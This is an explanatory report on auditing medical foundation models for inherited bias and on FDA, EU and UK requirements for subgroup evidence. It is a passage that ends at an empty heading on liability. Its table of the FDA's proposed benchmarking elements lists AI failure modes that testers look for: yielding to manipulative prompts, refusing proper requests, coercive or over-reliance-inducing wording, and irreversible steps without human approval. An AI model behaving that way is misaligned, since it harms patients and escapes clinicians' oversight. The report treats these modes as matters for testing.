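# Bias Audits for Foundation Models in Healthcare and Radiology: Accountability, Regulation and Pre-Clinical Testing

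## Foundation models in medicine and how bias is passed on

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on a very large and varied body of data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Companies and hospitals now adapt such models into medical products, such as software that marks suspicious areas on scans, drafts radiologists' reports or explains treatment to patients. Adaptation appeals mostly because it needs far less data than training a model from scratch. However, a product's maker may then depend on a component that it did not build and cannot inspect. If that component works worse for women than for men, or for children than for adults, the product may well do the same. Such a systematic difference is called an inherited bias when it comes from the pretrained model. A bias audit is a planned test of whether a product works differently for different groups of patients,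 with a record of the results and the decisions based on them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 devices with an AI component by June 2026, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

### Building a chest radiograph product

Suppose a company wants to sell software that detects pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse) on chest radiographs. Because it puts the product on the market, the company is the device manufacturer. It has a few thousand radiographs with reliable diagnoses, too few to train a good image model, so it uses one that another organisation, the model developer, has already trained. This pretrained part of the software, the backbone, turns each radiograph into a long list of numbers called features or an embedding.

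*Risk of Bias in Chest X-ray Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers trained one backbone, the CXR foundation model. They trained it first on a large collection of natural images, then on more than 800,000 chest radiographs from India and the United States. A program extracted disease labels for the radiographs from the radiologists' written reports. Supervised contrastive learning then adjusted the network so that radiographs with the same label received similar features and radiographs with different labels received dissimilar ones. Other developers train models without disease labels. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) lists one such model, CheXzero, which learned by matching each radiograph to its own report.

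The manufacturer now runs its own radiographs through the backbone and trains a much smaller model, the adapter, on the features that come out. The simplest adapter is a weighted sum. Write *x* for a radiograph, *f* for the backbone and *z* = *f*(*x*) for the features. The product's score is then

*s* = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*),

where *w* holds one weight for each feature, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the *w* and *b* that give high scores to radiographs with pneumothorax and low scores to the rest.

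A manufacturer can freeze the backbone, leaving *f* unchanged, or fine-tune it, letting training change the parameters of *f* along with *w* and *b*. Freezing takes less computation and fewer labelled images, and it can also be more accurate. Glocker and colleagues report that the developers of the CXR foundation model detected tuberculosis better with a frozen backbone than by fine-tuning the entire model on the complete dataset. A manufacturer that freezes its backbone therefore usually has a sound engineering reason.

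### Counting the product's errors

Before a radiologist can use a score, someone must choose the operating threshold, which is how high the score must be for the product to report a finding. The hypothetical counts below show the effect of this threshold in 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a pneumothorax according to a reference standard (the best available determination of who has the disease, such as the agreed reading of several experts).

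| Product's score | Patients with pneumothorax | Patients without pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 50 | 9 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 30 | 81 |
| 0.2 to just under 0.5 | 15 | 270 |
| Below 0.2 | 5 | 540 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the product flags 80 of the 100 patients who have a pneumothorax, so its sensitivity is 80%. It misses the other 20, so its false-negative rate is 20%. Sensitivity and the false-negative rate always add up to 100%. Of the 900 patients without a pneumothorax, the product correctly does not flag 810, so its specificity is 90%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raises sensitivity to 95% but reduces specificity to 60%, which increases the number of false alarms the radiologist has to dismiss from 90 to 360.

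The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the scores without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting a tie as half. The table gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs. Each of the 50 patients with the disease in the top row scores higher than 891 patients without it and ties with 9, which adds 895.5 to the total. Doing the same for every row gives a total of 81,765, and dividing by 90,000 gives an AUROC of about 0.91. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect product would give 1.

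Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can miss a serious fault. If the product gives every woman, sick or healthy, a somewhat lower score than it would give a man in the same condition, the order among the women stays the same, and so does their AUROC. But more of the sick women fall below the threshold, and the product misses them.

### What a frozen backbone passes on

Such a shift can begin in pretraining, before the manufacturer is involved, through the choice of patients or the labels. CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 radiographs that researchers often use for training, comes entirely from Stanford Hospital, and Matsuo and colleagues note that models trained only on adults transfer poorly to children. In ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 radiographs, a program assigned the labels from keywords in the reports, and later researchers found these labels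 noisy enough to impair models trained on them. Noise that affects all patients equally mostly reduces accuracy. But if the original radiologists had overlooked small pneumothoraces more often in women, contrastive training would have pulled those women's radiographs towards the healthy ones.

If half of the 100 patients with pneumothorax in the earlier example are women, the product might flag 45 of the 50 men and 35 of the 50 women at a threshold of 0.5. Overall sensitivity is still 80%, but the false-negative rate is 10% for men and 30% for women.

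If the backbone is frozen, how much of this bias the manufacturer can undo depends on which features differ between men and women. Let δ be the average difference between the features of men and of women who have a pneumothorax. Before σ is applied, their scores differ on average by *w* · δ, and the manufacturer can look for weights *w* that bring this product to zero. If δ involves features that have little to do with pneumothorax, this correction barely affects diagnostic performance. If the features that differ also help detect the disease, the correction discards diagnostic evidence and makes the product worse for everyone.

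The problem is harder to fix if the backbone gives a woman's small pneumothorax the same features as a healthy lung. Then *z* is identical for the two radiographs, and every adapter gives them the same score, however much data it is trained on. Separating them would require changing *f*, which is frozen.

Glocker and colleagues make the general point more cautiously, saying that a frozen backbone is "arguably" more likely to carry its biases forward and that fine-tuning could override them. They did not test this claim. Their experiment looked for traces of sex and race in the features, but did not compare frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same product. They also doubt that fine-tuning would make a model unlearn a bias, and warn that the model may pick up shortcuts from chance associations in the new training data. A manufacturer with a few thousand radiographs from one hospital has good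 reason to take that warning seriously.

Some manufacturers cannot retrain the foundation model they build on. In 2022 customers could use the CXR foundation model only through a programming interface, sending in a radiograph and receiving its features. The backbone stayed on the developers' computers, so every customer had to treat it as frozen. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a staff briefing for the agency's outside advisers, states that manufacturers may struggle to learn a foundation model's architecture, training method or datasets, and may find its biases especially difficult to identify or mitigate. It adds that a change in the foundation model's data could itself produce bias in the finished device. Updates can also cause problems because an adapter fitted to one version's features is not guaranteed to work on the next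 version's. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists version control among the safety-critical matters that a third-party model may influence.

The manufacturer can still measure bias in its own product, which requires only test patients and the product's outputs. It cannot correct the backbone, but it can switch to another one, retrain the adapter on better data, move the threshold, or narrow the intended use, which is its statement of what the product does and for which patients and users.

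### Where the concern began

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 and warned that every model adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects. The following year, Malwina Anna Wójcik discussed the opportunities and biases of these models in healthcare, and the prospects for regulating them in Europe, in a conference chapter. Walter Wiggins and Ali Tejani wrote about foundation models in radiology in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, covering natural language processing, which handles text such as radiology reports. Later in 2022, Glocker and colleagues cited both works for their ethical and regulatory concerns and examined a model that reads images. At that point, the worry was largely about what might happen once companies turned these models into products.

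### Products in use and under review

In September 2026 DeepHealth, a radiology software company, announced that the FDA had cleared Chest XRay, a product it built on a foundation model. Clearance means that the FDA found the product substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the software marks four categories of finding on a chest radiograph: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities of the mediastinum and hilum (the middle of the chest and the roots of the lungs), and abnormalities of the pleural space, including pneumothorax. European customers already use the same underlying model on more than 2.8 million examinations a year.

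DeepHealth itself describes its chest X-ray software as "one of the first" of its kind (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). Aidoc, another radiology AI company, had earlier received clearance for software that runs on its CARE1 foundation model and moves suspected rib fractures up the reading queue, according to a company announcement carried by The ICE Community. An exact count of such devices is hard to find. When the FDA updated its public list of AI devices in July 2025, it promised only to explore ways of tagging those that incorporate foundation models, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

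Software that drafts whole reports is at an earlier stage. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reported in June that the FDA had given a breakthrough designation to an Aidoc feature that would draft report text covering more than 100 findings. According to MedTech Dive, a subsidiary of the radiology group Radiology Partners holds the same designation for a similar tool. In late November, Harrison.ai announced a breakthrough designation for software that combines the current image with earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports.

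The FDA grants breakthrough designation to speed a promising device towards patients, but the device must still pass review before it can be sold. By the end of 2025 the FDA had granted 1,246 designations and 185 marketing authorisations for devices that held one, or about 15%. According to Harrison.ai's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), its software is for investigational use only. The company also reports that, across 14 types of finding, the software's drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. This average does not show whether the drafts recover as many missed findings in women as in men.

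DeepHealth, Aidoc and Harrison.ai present the foundation models they use as their own. They can presumably retrain these models if an audit finds a fault, which puts them in a better position than a manufacturer that rents access to another company's model.

### Has the FDA authorised a generative AI device?

Published accounts conflict on whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI product, meaning one that produces new content such as the text of a report. DeepHealth's clearance does not settle the question, because a foundation model need not be generative, and Chest XRay marks places on an image. The Congressional Research Service wrote on 10 June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative product. Fifteen days later UpDoc, whose software helps people with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, announced a clearance. UpDoc called its product the first cleared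 device software to use patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The consultancy Innolitics accepted the claim in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* and traced it to clearance K253281.

The FDA did clear UpDoc. According to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) database entry, it found the software substantially equivalent to an existing product on 23 December 2025 and classified it as a "Calculator, Drug Dose". The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* is consistent with that classification. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses and the rule for adjusting them, and the software computes each instruction from those settings. Later changes under the FDA-approved plan must keep the dosing logic deterministic,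 so that the same inputs always yield the same dose. The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but does not mention a language model or generative AI.

In its 2024 briefing, the FDA defined a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative methods are "integral to the device's output or functionality". In September 2026, nine months after the UpDoc decision, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI-enabled devices. Innolitics had to assume that UpDoc's June announcement referred to the December clearance, but the spokesperson was writing after both, so the count would cover the product either way. UpDoc may well use a language model to talk with patients. The FDA has not explained why it doesn't count the product as generative AI-enabled, but the most likely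 reason is that the calculator, not the language model, determines the dose. Innolitics interprets the design similarly, as a conversational interface around a clinical protocol.

The classification should not reassure an auditor much. Patients can report their blood glucose to UpDoc by voice. If a language model transcribes the speech and makes more errors with some accents than others, the deterministic calculator will more often work out doses from the wrong glucose value for patients with those accents.

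## What regulators ask for before a product is sold

### Is the software a medical device?

A manufacturer has to show a regulator how its software performs only if the law counts that software as a medical device. In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whatever technology it uses. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

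In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The exemption applies only if the software meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or monitoring instrument.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
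3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, and not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

The pneumothorax product from the previous section analyses radiographs, so it is a device even if it clearly shows the basis for its output. Software that advises patients directly fails the third condition. A language model that reads only finished radiology reports and suggests follow-up examinations to a doctor could meet the conditions, but its maker would have to show the doctor the basis for each suggestion, which is hard for a network with billions of parameters.

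The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies two of the questions the agency now considers: whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it, and whether the professional can review the basis for the recommendation. The revision is also more lenient. In the 2022 version, the FDA treated software that offered one specific recommendation as a device. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

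The exemption is based on the idea that a doctor who can check a recommendation will catch a bad one. This is reasonable for mistakes that show in a single patient but much less so for bias, because a doctor who sees one patient at a time has little chance of noticing that the software suggests follow-up less often for women than for men with the same findings. Exempt software can therefore have the kind of bias an audit looks for without any regulator having asked about it.

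### The three US review routes

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk), and the class largely decides how a product reaches the market. Most radiology AI takes the 510(k) route to clearance, in which the manufacturer compares its product with an older one, the predicate. An AI product can be equivalent to a predicate without AI that has the same intended use if, among other things, it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

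Under this comparison, a new product that misses more pneumothoraces in women than in men could in principle still be equivalent to its predicate, if the predicate has the same gap.

A product of low or moderate risk with no suitable predicate can take the De Novo route. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type and can attach special controls, which are legal requirements for every product of that type. Later manufacturers can use the 510(k) route, with the first product as the predicate, but they must meet the same controls. Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer's own evidence must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

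Special controls matter to auditors because they contain the closest thing to a binding US rule on subgroup testing. Federal regulations set them for software that draws a radiologist's attention to possible abnormalities (21 CFR 892.2070) and for software that moves urgent cases up the reading queue (21 CFR 892.2080). For both, the manufacturer must test on enough cases from "important cohorts" to estimate the product's performance in each, with confidence intervals. The regulations give as examples subsets that differ in clinically relevant confounders, effect modifiers, accompanying diseases or how the images were acquired.

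Sex, age and race are not among those examples. They might still count as effect modifiers, meaning characteristics that change how well the product works. But a manufacturer often cannot know whether sex is one until it has tested the product separately in men and women, so the rule leaves manufacturers considerable room to skip that testing.

### The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance that covers all three routes, describes in much more detail what the agency would like to see. According to the guidance, good results in some groups can hide bad results in others when a manufacturer reports only overall results. A product that performs badly in a group may be unsafe for that group, and the manufacturer may then have to narrow the intended use.

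The FDA recommends that manufacturers write a subgroup analysis plan before they test. The plan should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables such as severity, the clinical site and the equipment that acquired the data. Where relevant, it should also cover user skill and device configuration. Every performance estimate should come with a confidence interval.

Sites and equipment are on the list because a model can learn to recognise a scanner or a hospital instead of a disease. The FDA notes that this can make performance differ between demographic groups when those groups tend to go to different hospitals. Suppose most of the Black patients in a test set had their radiographs taken on one older machine, and the product misses more disease in those patients. To find out why, the manufacturer needs results by machine as well as by race, including results for some Black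 patients imaged on other machines.

The draft is fairly permissive about how many patients each subgroup needs. If a manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, its study needs enough patients to support that claim statistically. Otherwise the FDA asks only that the manufacturer try to include "reasonable numbers" so that the results are meaningful. If a test set includes 20 women with a pneumothorax and the product flags 16 of them, the sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. With 200 such women and the same sensitivity, it runs from about 74% to 85%. A manufacturer could follow the draft and honestly report the smaller sample, yet the result would be too imprecise to show readers whether the product is good or poor.

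The FDA will consider data sets with no demographic information, but it asks the manufacturer to explain why the information is missing, why the evidence is good enough without it, and how the manufacturer has controlled the resulting risks.

#### Thresholds

The FDA also recommends reporting performance at each operating point, with subgroup results for each one where applicable. An AUROC for each subgroup would not reveal a gap at a particular threshold. Some products let the hospital choose among several thresholds, and subgroup results at only one of them do not show how the product will perform for each subgroup at a hospital that picks another. The FDA wants the submission to explain how the manufacturer set the thresholds and the labelling to state which one is active.

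#### Independent test data

Test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the development data. A product that relies on a quirk in one hospital's data, such as a ruler that appears only in photographs of malignant skin lesions, will look accurate in any test that repeats the quirk. Developers should have no access to the test data, and the FDA also warns manufacturers against adjusting a model after seeing its test results.

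It is harder to show that test data are independent of training data when a product uses a third-party backbone. The manufacturer knows which hospitals supplied its own training images but may not know which supplied the pretraining images. If the test hospital was among them, the backbone has already learned from that hospital's patients and machines. The FDA asks manufacturers to name the pretraining data set and explain how they obtained the pretrained model, but some will be unable to do so. The agency has raised the idea of letting model developers file this information with it confidentially, which also bears on who is responsible for inherited bias.

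#### Where the patients come from

The FDA considers a single site generally inadequate for judging whether data represent the intended patients, but it suggests only that at least three geographically diverse US sites or health systems "may be appropriate" for clinical validation. It also mentions mixing large academic hospitals with community hospitals. Three university hospitals in distant cities would meet the suggested number but might still not represent most of the places where the product will be used.

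The FDA says that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data in validation than other devices do, because patients, medical practice and standards of care differ between countries. Even a large set of European examinations may therefore not be enough.

#### Testing the product with its users

For software that helps clinicians interpret images, the FDA usually expects the main evidence to come from a reader study, in which clinicians read the same cases with and without the product. How clinicians use the product can affect bias. Radiologists may catch the pneumothoraces that the product misses in women, which would shrink the gap between women and men, or they may look less carefully when the product flags nothing, which would preserve it. Testing the product alone cannot show which of these happens, and the FDA accepts that some products need both kinds of test.

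The FDA writes that telling users about a significant risk, including one that comes from poor performance in some groups, may not be an adequate control by itself. However, the draft sets no maximum acceptable gap, so a manufacturer could carry out every recommended analysis, find a large gap between men and women, and still have no threshold for judging whether the gap is acceptable.

### What is binding in the United States

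The draft binds neither manufacturers nor the FDA. The agency has printed "Draft – Not for Implementation" on each page and explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation. The final version would not be binding either. It would represent the agency's current thinking, and manufacturers could still satisfy the law in another way.

The FDA had not finalised the draft by early December 2026. For fiscal 2026 it had put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if resources allowed. In October 2026 the agency made finalising the guidance one of its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, along with drafting separate guidance on generative AI, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

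The device industry wants the FDA to change the draft first. According to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, two trade associations objected that the draft takes a one-size-fits-all approach, written for complex AI and neglecting simpler systems. Their objection is reasonable when applied to paperwork, but it is a weak argument against asking for subgroup results, since a simple model can fail a group of patients as easily as a complex one.

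FDA officials sometimes use firmer language than the draft. According to MedTech Dive, Michelle Tarver, director of the agency's device centre, told a conference in April 2026 that developers are required to train AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended population. The draft recommends this but does not require it. The binding requirements are in the statute and its regulations, including the special controls for particular device types. A 2022 law also requires sponsors of certain device studies to submit diversity action plans. These plans cover who takes part in a study and do not set a standard for how the product performs in each group.

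Although the FDA's recommendations are not legally binding, a company that ignores them risks questions and delay, because FDA reviewers decide whether its evidence is sufficient. Still, buyers cannot assume from FDA clearance that the manufacturer tested the product in every group on the draft's list.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

The 2025 draft suits products with a fixed output, such as a pneumothorax score. Software that writes a report or holds a conversation is harder to test because its possible inputs and outputs are practically unlimited. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper on such products with 26 questions for the public. The agency stresses on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not communicate what evidence the FDA will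 expect in future submissions.

#### The risk grid

The FDA proposes to place each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis is how independently the function acts. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), it has four positions:

- Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease.
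- Information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- Action under a professional's supervision.
- Fully autonomous action.

The other axis is the harm a wrong output could cause if someone relies on it, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid, while advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department is high, even though both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

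The FDA intends to judge a function by what it actually does, so a line telling patients to talk to their doctor would not make a directive output less directive. The agency may also place a function higher if patients use it directly or if it produces measurements whose basis users cannot verify, because in both cases users are less able to spot a mistake.

This reasoning also extends to bias, which the grid does not include. A wrong output may do more harm to patients who are less likely to get a second opinion, so the same function could belong in different positions on the grid for different groups.

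#### The ten benchmarking elements

For evidence before sale, the FDA takes its model from the way medicine examines doctors. No examiner tests a doctor on every case he or she might meet. Examiners test a range of competencies, and supervisors then watch the doctor at work. The equivalent of the examination is benchmarking, in which the manufacturer runs the finished device through large sets of prepared tests. Innolitics lists the ten elements the FDA proposes:

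| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising and escalating emergencies | Slow escalation, false reassurance, too many or too few alarms |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Yielding to manipulative prompts, drifting in long conversations, refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date |
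| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Errors on guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions or special populations |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Overlooked diagnoses, missing follow-up questions, settling too early on one answer |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Errors in doses or units, acceptance of implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Language patients cannot follow, coercive wording, encouragement of over-reliance |
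| Generalisability | Robustness | Different answers on repeated runs or after rewording |
| Generalisability | Subgroup performance | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy level |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and acting in several steps | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without human approval |

The 2025 list usefully adds dialect, accent and literacy, which can easily affect a conversation even though they hardly affect a radiograph. The manufacturer would test the device as patients and clinicians will use it, rather than the foundation model alone, so inherited bias would count against the product regardless of who introduced it. The FDA would expect the graders of the answers, whether people or language models, to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model developer.

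The FDA does not expect every element to apply to every device. Manufacturers would choose the elements that suit a device's intended use and risk. It is unclear when, if ever, the FDA would let a manufacturer leave out subgroup performance.

Treating subgroups as one item among ten is also risky. A device might answer general questions equally well for speakers of two dialects but recognise an emergency later for speakers of one. A tester who checks subgroups only on the general questions will miss this. It is safer to break down the results for the other elements by group as well, at least for emergencies and dosing.

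#### Clinical confirmation

Benchmarks cannot fully show how a device will perform with real patients, so the FDA would also ask for one or more of five forms of clinical confirmation. In a retrospective evaluation, the manufacturer runs the device on stored inputs from real patients. In a shadow deployment, the device runs in a live clinic, but nobody treating the patients sees its outputs. Standardised patient interactions use trained actors. In clinician adjudication, experts judge the device's outputs on real cases. A prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, is the most demanding option, and the FDA would not require one for every device.

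A retrospective study can suit a bias audit better than more demanding options. The manufacturer can search the archives of many hospitals for patients from a small group, whereas in a prospective study it has to wait for them to arrive. A shadow deployment covers the patients at one hospital, who may include very few people from that group.

For outputs with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. Either comparison can hide bias if the clinicians share it. For example, if radiologists overlook more small pneumothoraces in women, a device with the same gap would pass by matching the median radiologist. The FDA also acknowledges that some of these studies may lack the statistical power of traditional ones, and it asks how manufacturers should choose sample sizes. A study too small to judge a device overall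 will be almost useless for judging it in a minority of patients.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

In the paper's most contentious proposal, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitored the device more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for a decline in performance.

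Innolitics argues strongly for this exchange, which its author had proposed at an FDA hearing in 2024. A study before sale tests one version of a model in one population, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is paid to help companies bring devices to market, so it has an interest in lighter requirements before sale. But it is right that such a study covers only one version, because a generative product may change whenever the company behind its foundation model issues an update.

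The case for relying on monitoring after launch is much weaker for bias than for general performance. Monitoring reveals a missed pneumothorax only if somebody later establishes that the patient had one. Evidence on small groups also accumulates slowly. If a group makes up 5% of patients and one in ten of its members has the disease, a hospital must examine 20,000 patients to collect 100 cases from that group. In the meantime, the patients the manufacturer knew least about would carry most of the risk. The manufacturer could have gathered 100 such cases from archives before launch.

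It is also unclear whether the monitoring would happen. The FDA explained in its 2025 draft that it generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) product, though it can make one a special control after a De Novo request or a condition of premarket approval. When the agency earlier asked for comments on monitoring AI devices, the trade group AdvaMed opposed universal requirements and preferred existing quality rules, Healthcare Dive reported. Kayla Cristales, an attorney at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may rely heavily on companies to provide updates. If manufacturers get the lighter review and monitoring stays voluntary, patients will have no guarantee of monitoring to make up for it.

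If regulators accept less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards, they should still require any subgroup evidence that a manufacturer can collect before sale at reasonable cost. Monitoring should cover what no study before sale can reveal, such as the effect of a later update.

### Responses and doubts about legal authority

The FDA had received more than 500 comments when RAPS surveyed them in *GenAI*, and their advice conflicted. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-axis grid but asks the FDA not to apply it to software that does not meet the legal definition of a device.

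The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not explain which generative functions are devices. The agency also does not say how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. These are serious omissions for a manufacturer planning a study. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years, since the key guidance came years after the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019.

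It is unclear whether the FDA has the power to do all this, and the agency deliberately set that question aside in the paper. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, writes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation appear to fit existing processes, because they are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already carry out. The ideas for monitoring after sale may need new authority. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered in earlier guidance to accept less evidence before sale in exchange for more afterward, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

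Another doubt concerns the comparison with doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and fear confusion among regulators. In the United States, the states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. The closer a product comes to practising medicine, the less clear it is whether the states or the FDA should examine it. Neither doubt affects the paper's most relevant point here, which concerns subgroup performance. The FDA already asks about this for ordinary devices, and can ask the same about generative ones without a new theory of machine competence.

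Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has called on Congress to create a separate regulatory framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He wants these models to be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

### The European Union

Two EU laws apply to medical AI. The Medical Device Regulation has governed devices since 2021 and has no equivalent of the US exemption for decision support. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions falls at least into Class IIa, and into a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess products in these classes before they are sold.

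The manufacturer has to specify the intended patient groups and provide clinical evidence that the product is safe and performs as intended in them. This implies some subgroup evidence, since a company selling a product for adults and children needs evidence in both. But the Regulation has no list comparable to the FDA's, and much depends on what the notified body chooses to ask for.

The AI Act is more explicit. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. Article 10 requires the provider of such a system, normally the device manufacturer, to use training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended patients. The provider must examine the data for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable measures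 to detect, prevent and reduce them. The technical documentation must report accuracy for specific groups of intended patients, and the instructions must do so where appropriate. Because these are legal duties, the Act is stronger on subgroup evidence than anything that applies to all AI devices in the United States.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices. The individually listed uses also include the triage of emergency patients, so the earlier date may apply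 to triage software. Products already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

The 2028 date may still change. In December 2025, as part of a separate revision of the device rules, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. The EU would then have to write equivalent requirements into device law.

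#### Using sensitive data to look for bias

An auditor needs to know patients' ethnicity to compare results by ethnicity, but EU data protection law restricts the use of this information. The law treats racial or ethnic origin, like health data, as a special category of data. There are fewer difficulties with using sex and age, which are not in these categories.

The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment moved this permission into a new Article 4a and kept the test of strict necessity. It also extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to those that develop or use other AI systems and models. A hospital or the developer of a backbone could therefore rely on it for their own audits. Because the new article is among the Act's general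 provisions, they should not have to wait until 2028 to use it.

The conditions are strict. The organisation may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate for the purpose. It must limit access, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must also record why it needed them. The ban on sharing could complicate an audit by an outside firm, so a manufacturer that wants one would be wise to settle the arrangement with a data protection lawyer before collecting any data.

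### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices under 2002 regulations based on EU directives that the EU has since replaced. Manufacturers need clinical evidence for the intended use, but the regulations do not list subgroups. Great Britain still accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark, so a product may enter the market there based on its European evidence.

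In 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published voluntary guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices, including one that study participants and data should represent the intended patients. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American regulators, who are still preparing new rules for generative AI, discussed this work at a conference in Boston in October 2026.

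### Subgroup evidence by jurisdiction

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction and source | Subgroup evidence expected | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States: special controls for radiology software that detects or triages | Enough cases from important cohorts to estimate performance in each; sex, age and race not named | Binding for those device types |
| United States: January 2025 draft guidance | Results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment, at each operating point where applicable | Not binding; still a draft |
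| United States: August 2026 discussion paper | For generative devices, performance by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy level | None; a request for comments |
| European Union: Medical Device Regulation | Clinical evidence for the intended patient groups; no list of subgroups | Binding now |
| European Union: AI Act | Representative data, examination for bias, and accuracy for specific patient groups | Binding for medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
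| Great Britain: 2002 device regulations | Clinical evidence for the intended use; no list of subgroups | Binding now; the principles on representative data are voluntary |

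## Who answers for bias inherited from a pretrained model

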